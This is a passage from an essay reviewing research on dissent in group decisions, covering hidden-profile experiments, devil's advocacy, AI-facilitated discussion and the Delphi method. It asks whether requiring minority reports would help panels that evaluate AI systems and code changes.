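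In the analysis, the amount of discussion mattered more than its balance. But several earlier studies got groups to discuss more without improving their decisions, so Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think a group needs both more discussion and more balance. The experiment can't settle this because the researchers controlled who disagreed, but not how long people talked or how balanced the discussion was.

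A panel with only two possible verdicts is less likely to benefit from a mistaken dissenter. In the pilot task, the majority and the dissenter could both be wrong because there were four candidates. If a code change is either safe or unsafe, the majority must be right whenever the dissenter is wrong, so further discussion can't lead to a better verdict. Discussion can still uncover better reasons for a verdict. For example, the fifth evaluator may be wrong about the upload setting but lead a colleague to open the configuration file and notice another flaw that does make the change unsafe. Panels that choose among several risk levels or possible fixes have more to gain from a mistaken objection.

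The experiment also provides better evidence about s, the chance that a correct dissenter overturns the majority, than about f, the chance that a mistaken dissenter does. Thirteen successes in 20 groups suggest that s can be high. But no majority was right in the groups with partial information, so they provide no estimate of f.

If members of the 19 groups with full information chose as the pretest students did, about five or six of those groups began with two people who were right and one who was wrong. All 19 ended with the right answer, so mistaken dissenters probably did little damage there. This is a rough inference, and a persuasive dissenter who is wrong might have more influence on a less clear-cut question.

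Eleven more minutes of discussion among three people also adds about half an hour of working time per case. That is little for a decision to release a major model, but a lot if a panel judges thousands of outputs.

### When dissenters become advocates

Klocke (2007), in *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, tested disagreement with a modified version of the pilot task. The study used 30 groups of three people who already knew one another. In half of the groups, each member's information favoured a different candidate. This time the method worked, and 88% of participants preferred the intended candidate. Some groups also did a training exercise beforehand that warned them about either neglecting facts known to one person or sticking to a first choice.

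Disagreement made group members more one-sided in discussion, where they mainly mentioned facts that supported their own candidate. But it made them less biased towards their first choice when they weighed and recalled the evidence individually. Klocke's explanation for the reduced bias is that each candidate had an advocate, so everyone heard a fairer sample of the facts than any one speaker offered.

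Across all 30 groups, disagreement had no significant effect on the quality of their decisions. It appeared to help in the ten groups without special training, but the evidence was weak even by a lenient statistical test. With five groups in each combination of conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

Klocke suggests that the students in the earlier experiment may have held their preferences only weakly, because all of them had seen much the same balance of good and bad points. Disagreement may have made them less sure and more open. Klocke's participants had stronger reasons for their choices and may have tried to win the argument. A dissenter required to write a minority report could do the same, since writing a case for a verdict may make its author more committed to it. Klocke's result is a reason to ask a majority member to write a case too, so that readers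 don't depend on one advocate's selection of facts.

How carefully people read also matters. Klocke's groups tended to make better decisions when their members valued unfamiliar and unwelcome facts, but the number of facts a group mentioned had almost no relationship with the quality of its decision. The training got people to mention more facts but didn't improve their decisions. A panel could circulate every minority report and gain nothing if the majority dismisses whatever doesn't fit its verdict.

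### Why conflict goes with worse performance in working teams

Outside the laboratory, disagreement looks less helpful. Yuan, Yin and Sun (2025), in *The paradox of team conflict revisited*, combined 268 samples of teams from 251 articles. They found that every type of conflict went with worse performance, on a scale where −1 is a perfect negative correlation, 0 is none and 1 is a perfect positive one:

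- Task conflict, which is disagreement about the content and goals of the work, had a correlation of −0.09.
- Relationship conflict, or personal friction, had a correlation of −0.28.
- Process conflict, about how to carry out the work, had a correlation of −0.33.
- Status conflict, about who ranks above whom, had a correlation of −0.38.

Task conflict is the type of conflict closest to a dissenting verdict. Across the 211 samples that Yuan and colleagues analyzed, its correlation with performance was small enough to account for less than 1% of the differences between teams. Earlier reviews estimated the correlation at −0.23 from 25 samples in 2003 and −0.01 from 95 samples in 2012. Yuan and colleagues also found that it varies greatly between settings, with 80% of the underlying correlations between −0.48 and 0.30. If those correlations follow a bell curve, task conflict goes with better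 performance in roughly 38% of settings.

Correlations can't establish the claim in UIC Business' *The Myth of Productive Conflict*, a summary from Yuan's university, that all forms of conflict "undermine team outcomes". Teams may argue because they are failing, and people who know that their team did badly may remember more conflict. The correlation was more negative by 0.14 in studies that measured conflict and performance at the same time, and by 0.18 in studies where teams rated their own performance. Both differences are larger than the average correlation. Measuring performance later doesn't fully solve the problem, because weak teams may argue more from the beginning.

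The meaning of "conflict" probably explains more. Yuan and colleagues included only conflict that team members reported, while Schulz-Hardt and colleagues recorded which candidate each person preferred before anyone had spoken. Group members who start with different preferences can discuss them calmly and never think of it as conflict.

The wording of the questionnaires supports this explanation. The most widely used one asks about conflicts and disagreements in general, while a newer one asks about debates and discussions. In studies that used the newer one, the correlation between task conflict and performance was 0.29 higher, and task conflict overlapped much less with personal friction. In samples where the two overlapped more, task conflict was associated with worse performance. Some of what teams report as disagreement about the work is therefore probably personal friction.

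Task conflict looked most harmful in production and service teams, which rely on routine coordination, whereas an oversight panel makes judgments. Task conflict also had a more negative correlation with a team's general effectiveness than with the quality of its decisions. But it had no significant positive correlation with any measure of performance, including decision quality, so the difference in tasks alone can't explain why disagreement helped in the experiments.

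Yuan and colleagues tested most of these study features one at a time, and the features may overlap, so adding the differences together would not give a reliable corrected figure. The most plausible reading is that different starting views help a group when they bring out facts, but that the benefit disappears when people experience the disagreement as a fight. The students in the pilot experiment spent only about 100 minutes together, while members of a standing panel have to keep working with each other. A rule that often makes the same person write against the same colleagues could turn a technical disagreement into a personal one.

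### Panels that all see the same evidence

In a hidden-profile experiment, a dissenter helps by getting members to share information that only they have. On many oversight panels, members have no such information. Kohli's nine LLM judges all read the same prompt, and graders of an exam answer all read the same answer. Dissent would probably help such panels less than it did in the pilot experiment.

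Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. All three members received the same half of the facts, and each remaining fact went to only one member. The groups spent more time discussing the facts everyone knew, but only discussion of the other facts affected the quality of their decisions.

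When everyone has the same evidence, combining separate judgments can work well. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups to identify the culprit in a criminal case. When all members had the same clues, groups of strangers did best, and they tended to combine their individual conclusions. When some clues were known to only one member, groups that included people who knew each other did best, because they pooled what they knew. A panel of independent evaluators with identical files resembles the groups of strangers, so a vote may work better than a discussion.

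When evidence is scattered among a panel's members, the simplest improvement is to share all of it with everyone. In the pilot experiment, groups with full information chose correctly every time, compared with 62% for groups that had partial information and an advocate for the best candidate. If only the fifth evaluator can access the configuration file, the panel should give the other four access before it asks anyone for a minority report.

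But people who see the same evidence don't necessarily notice the same things, and an observation that only one evaluator has made can be as valuable as a document that only one has received. In the study by Kim and colleagues, human reviewers of the same scientific paper rarely made the same criticisms. A long code change or a transcript of an AI agent's work gives evaluators just as many chances to overlook something. *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies of about 4,800 groups and found that groups that shared more information tended to perform better on every type of task compared, including tasks without a hidden profile.

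When all panel members have the same evidence, a minority report is most useful if it points the others to something they missed, such as a line of code or a step in the transcript. If they have already examined that part and reached a different conclusion, the report gives them an argument but no new fact. A panel could distinguish these cases by having every evaluator, before seeing anyone else's verdict, note which parts of the material they checked.

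## Does an assigned devil's advocate work as well?

If all five evaluators pass the code change, the panel can hear a case against it only by asking somebody to make one. The Catholic Church began doing this in 1587, as Charlan Nemeth recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions*. A devil's advocate argued against candidates for sainthood, for example by claiming that their miracles were fraudulent. The Church abolished the traditional post in 1983, but by then management researchers had turned the idea into a procedure for business decisions and begun to test it.

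These tests help show whether an objection still works when everyone knows that a devil's advocate was told to make it.

### How the procedures work

In the version of devil's advocacy given in the University of Udine's *Dialectical Approach*, there is a single critic:

1. A manager puts forward a plan.
2. An appointed critic searches it for inconsistencies, inaccuracies and irrelevant material.
3. The critic writes a report, or confronts the manager in front of the people who will decide.
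4. Those people accept the plan, change it or develop it again.

The critic doesn't have to offer anything better, and the method tends to dwell on the negative. A related procedure, dialectical inquiry, calls for a rival plan:

1. One group writes a plan and lists the main assumptions behind it.
2. A second group thinks of a plausible alternative to each assumption, uses these alternatives to find new data and reinterpret the old, and builds a counter-plan.
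3. Both groups present their plans to a review group that includes the senior manager, and probe each other's weak points. A facilitator keeps the contest friendly.
4. Everyone then works together to agree on a list of assumptions, devising simple tests for some that are still in dispute, and writes a new plan.

Suppose the evaluators passed the code change because they assumed no customer still uses the old upload setting. A devil's advocate might point out that nobody had checked. In a dialectical inquiry, a second team would assume some customer does use it, work out what an attacker could then do, and propose a safer version. The two teams could settle the question by searching the service's logs.

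### Better than no organised criticism

In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan had groups work on a business case using devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or consensus, in which members look for a plan they can all accept. Judges rated the groups' assumptions and plans. Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both led to better decisions than consensus, but participants liked them less.

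Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, got a similar result with middle managers on a fast track to promotion. Managers in the conflict groups reported rethinking their own assumptions more but were less willing to accept their group's decisions. The two conflict procedures did equally well. With practice, groups using any of the three approaches made better decisions in less time, and their members reacted more favourably. This is mildly reassuring for a standing panel, whose members would have to use such a procedure repeatedly.

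One explanation is that conflict helps a group use its members' abilities. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared each group's work with the average quality of its members' individual work. Groups that used either conflict procedure did significantly better than that average, but consensus groups did not.

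Researchers have also used a weaker comparison, an expert-based approach, in which the group receives a recommended plan and nobody is assigned to criticise it. Charles Schwenk published a meta-analysis of this research in 1990. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk (1995) wrote that both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry had outperformed the expert-based approach in past experiments. In their own experiment, groups with a devil's advocate considered more solutions and chose a better one than groups using dialectical inquiry or the expert-based approach.

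The extra criticism can take time. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry, but took longer to make their plans.

People don't always dislike the conflict. Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, repeated the 1986 design with a computerised business game instead of the written case. This time members were more satisfied with both conflict procedures than with consensus, and many found the structured debate exhilarating. But the experiments were small, with four groups of students and two groups of managers for each procedure. Chanin and Simko also treated higher spending on factories and research as a sign of better long-term planning, which is questionable because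 a company can invest too much.

Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies from the previous fifty years. The experiments, mostly on students, favoured devil's advocacy, while case and field studies of working managers supported dialectical inquiry. Fjermestad notes that leadership played a part in the organisations but not in the experiments. Managers also have to carry out the plan they choose, so dialectical inquiry, which ends with a plan, may suit them better than devil's advocacy, which ends with a list of faults.

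This is fairly good evidence that a group without a critic gains from appointing one. But the comparison is with consensus or expert advice, so it doesn't show whether an advocate could replace a dissenter already on the panel.

### Worse than a sincere dissenter

Nemeth and colleagues tested this in two experiments published in 2001. In the first, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight ranges from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Everyone began with a figure below $150,000.

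The participants believed they were reading one another's arguments, but the researchers had written all the messages in advance. Each participant learned that two of the others also favoured low compensation. In one condition, the remaining person, B, agreed as well. In another, B sincerely argued for high compensation. In a third, B made identical arguments because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. The last two conditions therefore differed only in what the participants believed about B.

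Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides about equally. Those who had faced an advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original position, so the exercise seems to have helped them defend the view it was meant to make them doubt. On the code panel, four evaluators who had just read a role-played objection might leave the meeting with more reasons to think the change is safe.

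Participants in that experiment didn't know what the advocate really believed, which might explain the result. So Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of advocate:

- an advocate whose own view nobody knew
- an advocate who was known to agree with the majority
- an advocate who was known to believe the view that the experimenter had asked for

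Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds. The dissenter was an accomplice who typed the same scripted comments in every condition. Participants then suggested as many solutions as they could, and the researchers counted the ideas and rated their quality.

Only the sincere dissenter led people to suggest more and better solutions. The three kinds of devil's advocate did no better than one another, so it made no difference whether the advocate believed the argument. The advocate whom everyone knew to hold the minority view is the closest match in this research to a required minority report. That advocate used the same words as the sincere dissenter, so being asked to play devil's advocate was apparently enough to remove the benefit.

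Neither experiment measured whether people made accurate decisions. The first involved a figure for pain and suffering, which has no correct value, and the second rated ideas rather than a final choice. The scripts also kept dissenters from answering objections raised in discussion. A sincere dissenter can probably answer these better than an assigned advocate, so the experiments may understate the value of sincerity.

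*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) describes an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Some groups all favoured the same option at the start, while others were split two to one. Some groups of each kind had a devil's advocate. Before deciding, groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour, and real disagreement did more to prevent this than an advocate did. The members' confidence explained an important part of the result, probably because a group with a real doubter is less sure of itself and so reads more of the other side's evidence.

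This gives sincere dissent an advantage on a measure that matters in practice, because an evaluator who is confident that the upload code is safe has little reason to open the configuration file. But the experiment measured what information groups looked for, and a balanced search doesn't always produce a better verdict.

### Where an advocate helped

The strongest case for combining real dissent with an assigned devil's advocate comes from an experiment on escalation of commitment, the tendency to stay with a losing course of action or put more into it. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) asked people individually how they would divide money between two alternatives. They used the answers to form groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed, and gave some groups a devil's advocate. Over a series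 of decisions, escalation fell in the groups that had both real disagreement and an advocate.

A required minority report also combines real disagreement with a formal duty to argue, although in these groups the advocate and the dissenter could be different people. The advocate's role may have kept the disagreement going over several rounds, when a lone dissenter might have tired of raising it. An oversight panel faces a similar risk when it reviews the sixth version of a system after approving the first five. Less escalation isn't always an improvement, though, because a project that has lost money may still be worth finishing.

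Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, tested devil's advocates on a murder mystery with a right answer. Each group member held a clue needed to identify the murderer, and groups with a devil's advocate solved the mystery more often than groups that discussed it freely. The groups with an advocate also had more personal friction, which the researchers thought might make a decision harder to carry out. Based on similar experiments, they expected an advocate to help less when the facts that everyone shares point more strongly to the wrong answer.

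The advocate's instructions may help explain the success. In *Devil's Advocates*, Roberto (2012) reports that the researchers asked the advocate to question assumptions, probe lines of thinking and encourage people to think differently. Such an advocate can ask where a suspect was that evening without claiming to believe he is innocent. A good question may bring out a missing fact from somebody else's notes even if the person asking has no doubts. Roberto and colleagues didn't observe the advocates at work, so this explanation is a guess.

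In the experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, sincere dissent had a large effect on a similar task, but nobody played devil's advocate. The two results therefore don't show which works better.

### AI models as devil's advocates

An AI model can play devil's advocate without making enemies in the group. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* with 48 people in 12 groups. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", and the seniors could decide whether the junior received a bonus. In one task the group chose an employee to promote, and in the other a business partner. The researchers told the seniors that the company needed stability and the junior to show results through ambitious choices, so the two sides tended to disagree without a script.

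In one of the two tasks, GPT-4o joined the chat about every eight messages and questioned the view that was winning. Everyone rated the experience on seven-point scales.

| Average rating | Juniors without AI | Juniors with AI | Seniors without AI | Seniors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 3.67 | 4.08 | 5.94 | 6.17 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.92 | 4.68 | 5.50 | 5.84 |
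| Satisfaction with the decision | 4.08 | 4.96 | 5.72 | 6.19 |
| Mental workload | 4.37 | 4.53 | 3.79 | 3.98 |

Both kinds of satisfaction rose significantly among juniors and seniors. The changes in psychological safety and workload were small enough to be chance, but with only 12 juniors the experiment could have missed a real change. One junior said afterwards, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Asch similarly found that a single ally makes it easier to resist a majority, even if the ally is wrong. But one senior said they started to ignore the AI as the discussion went on, and another junior doubted that it was worth the effort if the outcome stayed the same.

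The tasks had no right answer, so the ratings measure how people felt about their decisions, not whether the AI improved them. Lee and colleagues think the AI helped mainly by making the discussion more open, since its arguments seldom changed the decision directly.

The same team then tried to protect dissenters by hiding their identities. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), 96 people worked in 24 groups with the same three-to-one hierarchy. One version of the system posted its own counterarguments. Another also let the junior send it a private objection, which it reworded and posted as its own. Because the AI also posted counterarguments of its own, the seniors couldn't tell which ones came from the junior.

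The researchers expected this disguise to make juniors feel safer. Juniors took part more, but they felt less safe and less satisfied. The AI's own counterarguments improved the atmosphere and people's satisfaction. The disguise made a sincere objection look assigned, and its author could not take credit for it or openly defend it. The juniors chose whether to send anything, so the experiment doesn't test a duty to dissent. But it suggests that passing a minority report through an anonymous AI channel may not put its author at ease.

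A larger experiment did measure accuracy. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. For each candidate, every member knew four facts that the whole group shared and two that the other members didn't know, and each member's facts favoured a different candidate. In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat without knowing the facts. It could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member to speak, or play devil's advocate when people agreed too quickly.

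Groups with the AI chose the best candidate 56.5% of the time, compared with 32.6% for groups without it. The result was the same whether GPT-5 wrote to the whole group or privately to each member. When it wrote to the group, members revealed an average of 2.3 privately held facts about the best candidate, up from 1.7 without the AI.

Most participants received a devil's-advocate message, but nearly all received a summary too, so nobody can tell how much the advocacy contributed. Córdova and colleagues counted a decision as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and the odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high in the groups with AI. Some of the improvement may therefore come from persuading the last holdout in groups where two people already had the right answer. These groups began in disagreement and needed help to agree, whereas a devil's advocate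 is supposed to bring disagreement to groups that agree too readily.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the experiments make different comparisons. An assigned advocate can be better than no critic but worse than a sincere one. The management experiments support the first claim, while Nemeth's experiments and the 2002 study support the second.

In Valacich and Schwenk's experiment, groups with an advocate considered more solutions, whereas Nemeth's advocates didn't get people to suggest more. One likely reason is that Nemeth's advocates followed a script. Holding the arguments constant was the right way to isolate sincerity, but it kept the advocates from looking for problems that no one else would have found, which is the main way an advocate can be useful. The studies also measured different outcomes. Nemeth counted what individuals thought of afterwards,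 while Valacich and Schwenk looked at what a group produced together.

Criticism can be useful even when everyone knows the critic is playing a role, because groups that openly assigned an advocate still made better plans. Knowing this probably matters little when the advocate makes a factual claim that an engineer can test. But if the advocate says that the panel is accepting too much risk, the other members have to decide how seriously to take the objection, and they may reasonably ask whether the advocate believes it.

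None of these experiments gives a good estimate of how often an advocate talks a group out of a correct decision, which is f in the earlier formula for the value of a report.

### A dissenter who is sincere but has no choice

Nemeth's second experiment is the main reason to worry about required reports. Participants came up with no more solutions after hearing an advocate they knew believed the argument than after hearing the other advocates. Proving that the fifth evaluator really believes the change is unsafe, for example by recording each verdict before the discussion, may therefore not be enough.

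A required report differs from that condition, in which the experimenter asked the advocate to play a part that happened to match the advocate's views. Under a reporting rule, evaluators would have to explain verdicts they had already given, much as a court asks judges for their reasons. Readers may treat an explanation as more sincere than a performance. A researcher could test this by adding a condition to Nemeth's design in which the dissenter votes first and must then explain the vote under a rule that everyone knows about.

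Nemeth suggests that role-play also works poorly because nobody can persuade someone playing a role to change position. Making verdicts final before anyone learns who has to write a report has a similar drawback, because the others have less reason to argue with a dissenter who can no longer change the verdict. A panel could use the first verdicts to decide who writes, then let everyone vote again after reading the reports.

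Nemeth is more favourable to one kind of compulsory dissent. In an interview with Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes the investment firm Finchwood Capital, which, after deciding to buy a stock, requires a written case against buying it. The work takes several days, and the memo has to stand up to questioning. Nemeth calls this about as close to genuine dissent as a procedure can get. The interview gives no evidence that the memos improved the firm's returns, and the 2001 experiments give reason to doubt that readers would respond to the memos as they would to a real dissenter.

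But the memo is supposed to change the mind of its writer, who starts out agreeing with the majority. With a required minority report, the writer is the one evaluator who already has doubts. If spending days writing makes people reconsider, the code panel might learn more by asking one of the four evaluators who passed the change to write the case against it, and asking the dissenter to check that the case is fair. A unanimous panel could also assign one of its members to write the opposing case.

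## What happens when outliers are required to give reasons?

Organisers of expert panels that use the Delphi method have long asked members with unusual answers to explain them in writing. In this method, experts answer the same questions over several rounds, separately and anonymously, and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023), in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*, trace the method to researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in the late 1940s and early 1950s. Delphi outliers actually hold the views they explain, but they argue for them because the organisers ask them to. The method is therefore closer to a required minority report than any of the experiments on devil's advocates.

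### How the Delphi method works

Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, explains the procedure with a forecast of the world's population in 2000:

1. Each expert writes down an estimate and rates his or her own competence on the question.
2. The organisers send everyone the median and the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers. The experts may revise their estimates, and they give their reasons.
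3. The organisers send out the new median and range with a summary of the reasons for high and low estimates. The experts criticise these reasons and explain which ones they find unconvincing.
4. The experts read a summary of the counter-arguments and give a final estimate. The median of these estimates is the panel's answer.

Experts who expected a small population cited better birth control, for example, while those who expected a large one cited medical advances that would lower death rates.

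In Brown's version, everybody is asked for reasons. Helmer-Hirschberg's *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (1967) describes one that focuses on people outside the interquartile range, who are invited to defend or reconsider their answers. Like a required minority report, this rule gives dissenters a choice between writing a defense and changing their minds.

The rule is less isolating than a minority report, though. About half of a Delphi panel can fall outside the interquartile range, whereas on the code-change panel only the fifth evaluator would have to write a report. Delphi outliers are also anonymous to the other members, who usually read the organisers' summary of their arguments. If the rule makes people give up their views even under these conditions, a signed minority report could do so more often.

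### Do the reasons make a panel more accurate?

In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) tested the outlier rule on students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. They estimated almanac figures, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. In one experiment, students had to give reasons in the second round if their answers fell outside the interquartile range of the first. The researchers summarised these reasons and sent them out before the third round. A control group received only medians and quartiles.

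The reasons didn't make the group's answers more accurate or increase their improvement from round to round. In another of Dalkey's experiments, small groups who exchanged reasons gave their most accurate answers in the second round and got worse after that. There was no control group, so it's unclear whether exchanging reasons caused the decline.

This is the most direct test of requiring outliers to give reasons, and the result is discouraging, but the evidence is weak. None of the changes was statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. More importantly, the students were guessing, and a student who guessed high could offer the others little except the thinking behind the guess. Dalkey warned that adding more opinions might soon stop helping, but that hard information could be different. The fifth evaluator can offer hard information by naming a file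 and a setting, which the other four can check by opening the file.

Later experiments on reasons were more encouraging. *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting techniques* (Rowe and Wright, 1996) compared forecasters who read other people's reasons with forecasters who saw only the group's median or simply answered again. Those who read reasons were less inclined to change their forecasts, but the changes they made tended to improve accuracy. An oversight panel would want the same pattern, with readers resisting most objections but accepting the good ones.

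In *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures*, Rowe, Wright and McColl (2005) found that forecasts improved after people saw either a statistical summary or written reasons from others, but not after they simply answered again. However, majorities pulled minorities towards them even when the majority was wrong, whether people saw statistics or written reasons. These studies involve genuine disagreement, but they test the effect of reading reasons more than the effect of requiring only outliers to give them.

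Anonymity doesn't remove all social pressure. Bolger and Wright argue in *Improving the Delphi process* that panellists may take another member's confidence as a sign of status, and that confidence is a poor guide to expertise. Dalkey's data support the second point. The correlation between students' confidence and their accuracy varied from 0.07 to 0.65 between groups, and the students who rated themselves most highly were no more accurate than everyone together. A group's average confidence was much more useful, since groups made smaller errors on questions they felt surer about. So a panel that reads a minority report should probably ignore how certain its author sounds, but might learn something from how unsure the panel is as a whole.

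### Written reasons or a meeting?

The outlier rule replaces discussion with written exchanges, which would be a mistake if people argue better face to face. Dalkey compared the two methods using ten graduate students in two groups of five. Each group answered half of the 20 questions through discussion and half by anonymous questionnaire. The questionnaire gave the more accurate answer on 13 questions and discussion on seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

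In another experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions, saw the group's median and quartiles, and answered again. The group's median became more accurate on eight questions and less accurate on four. They then discussed the questions in twos and threes, which changed the median on more questions but with little overall improvement, since it became more accurate on nine and less accurate on eight.

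A study by Robert Campbell seems to show a clearer advantage for Delphi. Dalkey reports that business students who used it made the better forecast for 13 of 16 economic indicators, while students who worked in their own way did better on two. In *Delphi Assessment*, which RAND itself published, Sackman (1974) attacks the method at length and calls this a straw-man comparison because the rival groups had no leader and had to keep to a fixed timetable.

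This is consistent with the hidden-profile experiments, in which discussion helped because members held facts that the others lacked. Students guessing about telephones in Africa have no such facts to exchange. Written reasons may be enough for a panel whose members have read the same file, but being able to question the dissenter matters more when members know different things.

### More agreement than accuracy

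The Delphi method is very good at making people agree. Brown describes an early application in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut a country's munitions output by a given amount. The highest estimate was about 100 times the lowest at the start and three times the lowest at the end, but nobody could check whether the experts had moved closer to the truth.

Almanac questions have known answers, so researchers can check how accurate a group's estimates are. In a 1964 experiment that Brown also describes, RAND staff who received feedback from one another agreed more closely than a control group that simply answered twice, but by the second round their median was no more accurate.

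In Dalkey's larger set of experiments, the group's median became more accurate between the first and second rounds on 89 questions and less accurate on 51, and stayed the same on 80. But people moved towards the median much more strongly than they moved towards the truth. They were more likely to change an answer the further it was from the median.

People who kept their first answers were on average more accurate than people who changed them. But most of those who kept their answers were already close to the median, so this result isn't evidence in favour of stubborn dissenters.

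The convergence also made agreement a less reliable sign of accuracy. In the first round, a group's spread of answers was a fair guide to its error, and groups that agreed closely tended to be nearly right. After feedback, groups that agreed just as closely made larger errors. An oversight panel that votes again after reading a minority report should keep the first vote on record, because five passes from evaluators who worked alone are better evidence of safety than four passes and a flag that became a pass in the second round.

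The vote count alone can push people towards the majority view. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) describes an experiment by Barrios and colleagues in which participants were more likely to move towards the group's opinion if they saw that more than 75% of the group shared it. When four of five evaluators vote to pass, the majority is 80%, so the fifth may be swayed if they learn the count before writing their report.

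### Do people change their answers to avoid writing?

Several writers on Delphi believe that some dissenters give in just to save trouble. Sackman suspected that by the third or fourth round even determined holdouts give in, to spare everyone another "dreary" set of questions. Khodyakov and colleagues warn that extra rounds could encourage "forced consensus", in which people with unusual views change their answers just to finish. Schifano and Niederberger list agreeing with the majority to end the process as one way experts might save effort.

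These warnings are conjecture, since Sackman gave no data on them and Schifano and Niederberger present them as theory. They also concern the wish to avoid another round, which isn't quite the same as the wish to avoid writing a justification. If anything, the wish to finish pressures everybody, while a reporting duty gives only the outlier a reason to switch.

In Dalkey's data, many people moved exactly to the nearest quartile, more than one would expect if they were simply drifting towards the median. Dalkey's explanation is that the researchers had shown people the quartiles, which gave them a convenient number to move to. People might also move to the quartile to avoid writing, because the outlier rule requires reasons only from those outside the quartiles, but most of Dalkey's experiments didn't ask outliers for reasons.

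A proper test would give two groups the same feedback and tell only one of them that outliers must give written reasons. If more people in that group moved their answers inside the range, the difference would measure how much dissent the requirement suppresses. If the questions had known answers, researchers could also check whether the people who moved had been right at first. That matters more for an oversight panel, because a rule that mainly removes careless flags would do some good.

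Giving reasons may add little work. Sackman took part in two Delphi studies and found that each question took about one minute with few comments and about two with detailed justifications. This is one person's experience with short forecasting questions, and explaining a security hole would take far longer. Even on a routine task, though, doubling the time might tempt someone with hundreds of items to avoid dissenting.

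Some dissenters leave instead of changing their answers. Belton, Wright and colleagues, in *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, note that when many people drop out of a Delphi study, dissenters are more likely to be among them. The final figures then show more agreement even though nobody has been persuaded. Members of a standing oversight panel can't leave as easily mid-case, but a human reviewer who keeps having to write reports might ask for other work.

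Showing dissenters their own first answers may help them keep their positions. Schifano and Niederberger cite an experiment by Meijering and Tobi in which experts changed their judgments less often if they could see their earlier answers. This had no measurable effect on the final level of consensus.

### The surgeons who had to explain their dissent

One recent panel came close to requiring minority reports. For *Consensus Statements Among European Sleep Surgery Experts on Tongue, Hypopharynx, and Supraglottis*, Olszewska, De Vito and colleagues (2025) asked 12 surgeons from seven countries to agree or disagree with 147 statements about how to assess patients who snore or stop breathing in their sleep. Consensus meant that at least ten of the 12 took the same side. In the third and last round, the organisers asked all panellists to identify statements on which they were in a minority of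 one, two or three, and to explain their dissent.

| Round | All 12 on the same side | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | Statements with consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 26 | 20 | 98 (66.7%) |
| 2 | 62 | 24 | 20 | 106 (72.1%) |
| 3, with reasons requested | 83 | 22 | 10 | 115 (78.2%) |

These counts come from the paper's results; its abstract gives a final figure of 73.2%. Olszewska and colleagues think the request may have made panellists focus more on nuances and therefore agree more.

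The number of statements with consensus rose by eight in the second round and nine in the third, while the number with unanimity rose by ten and then by 21. The larger rise in unanimity in the third round is what one would expect if the request for reasons mainly affected the small minorities it was aimed at.

The dissenters can't have won the others over with their reasons, because there was no later round in which anyone could respond to them. On most of the newly unanimous statements, the one or two remaining dissenters must have joined the majority. There are at least four explanations for why they did:

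- They thought about the statement again and decided that the majority was right.
- They noticed a slip. The full set had 380 statements, including those on surgical treatment, and some lone dissents were probably mistakes in filling in the form.
- They still disagreed but didn't think the point was worth a written explanation.
- They would have moved anyway, as people in Delphi studies tend to do from round to round.

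The first two would improve the panel's verdicts, while the third would hide real disagreement from the doctors who rely on them. The numbers would look the same in all three cases. There was no control group, and the statements have no known correct answers to show whether the surgeons who changed sides were right.

The result would be easier to interpret if the organisers also asked people who changed their answers to say why. Switching would then no longer save any work, and the explanations would help to distinguish people who had corrected a slip from those who had reconsidered. An oversight panel could likewise ask any evaluator who withdraws a flag for a one-sentence explanation.

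Dissenters' reasons also have to reach readers. Schifano and Niederberger reviewed 287 Delphi studies in the health sciences and found that 62% didn't report how they analysed the answers to open questions. Studies that collect objections but publish only percentages lose most of what the dissenters contributed. Nasa, Schultz and Battaglini (2026), in *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned*, argue that researchers should report lasting disagreement as carefully as agreement, because such disagreement often shows where doctors are really uncertain.

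### Annotators who argue about labels

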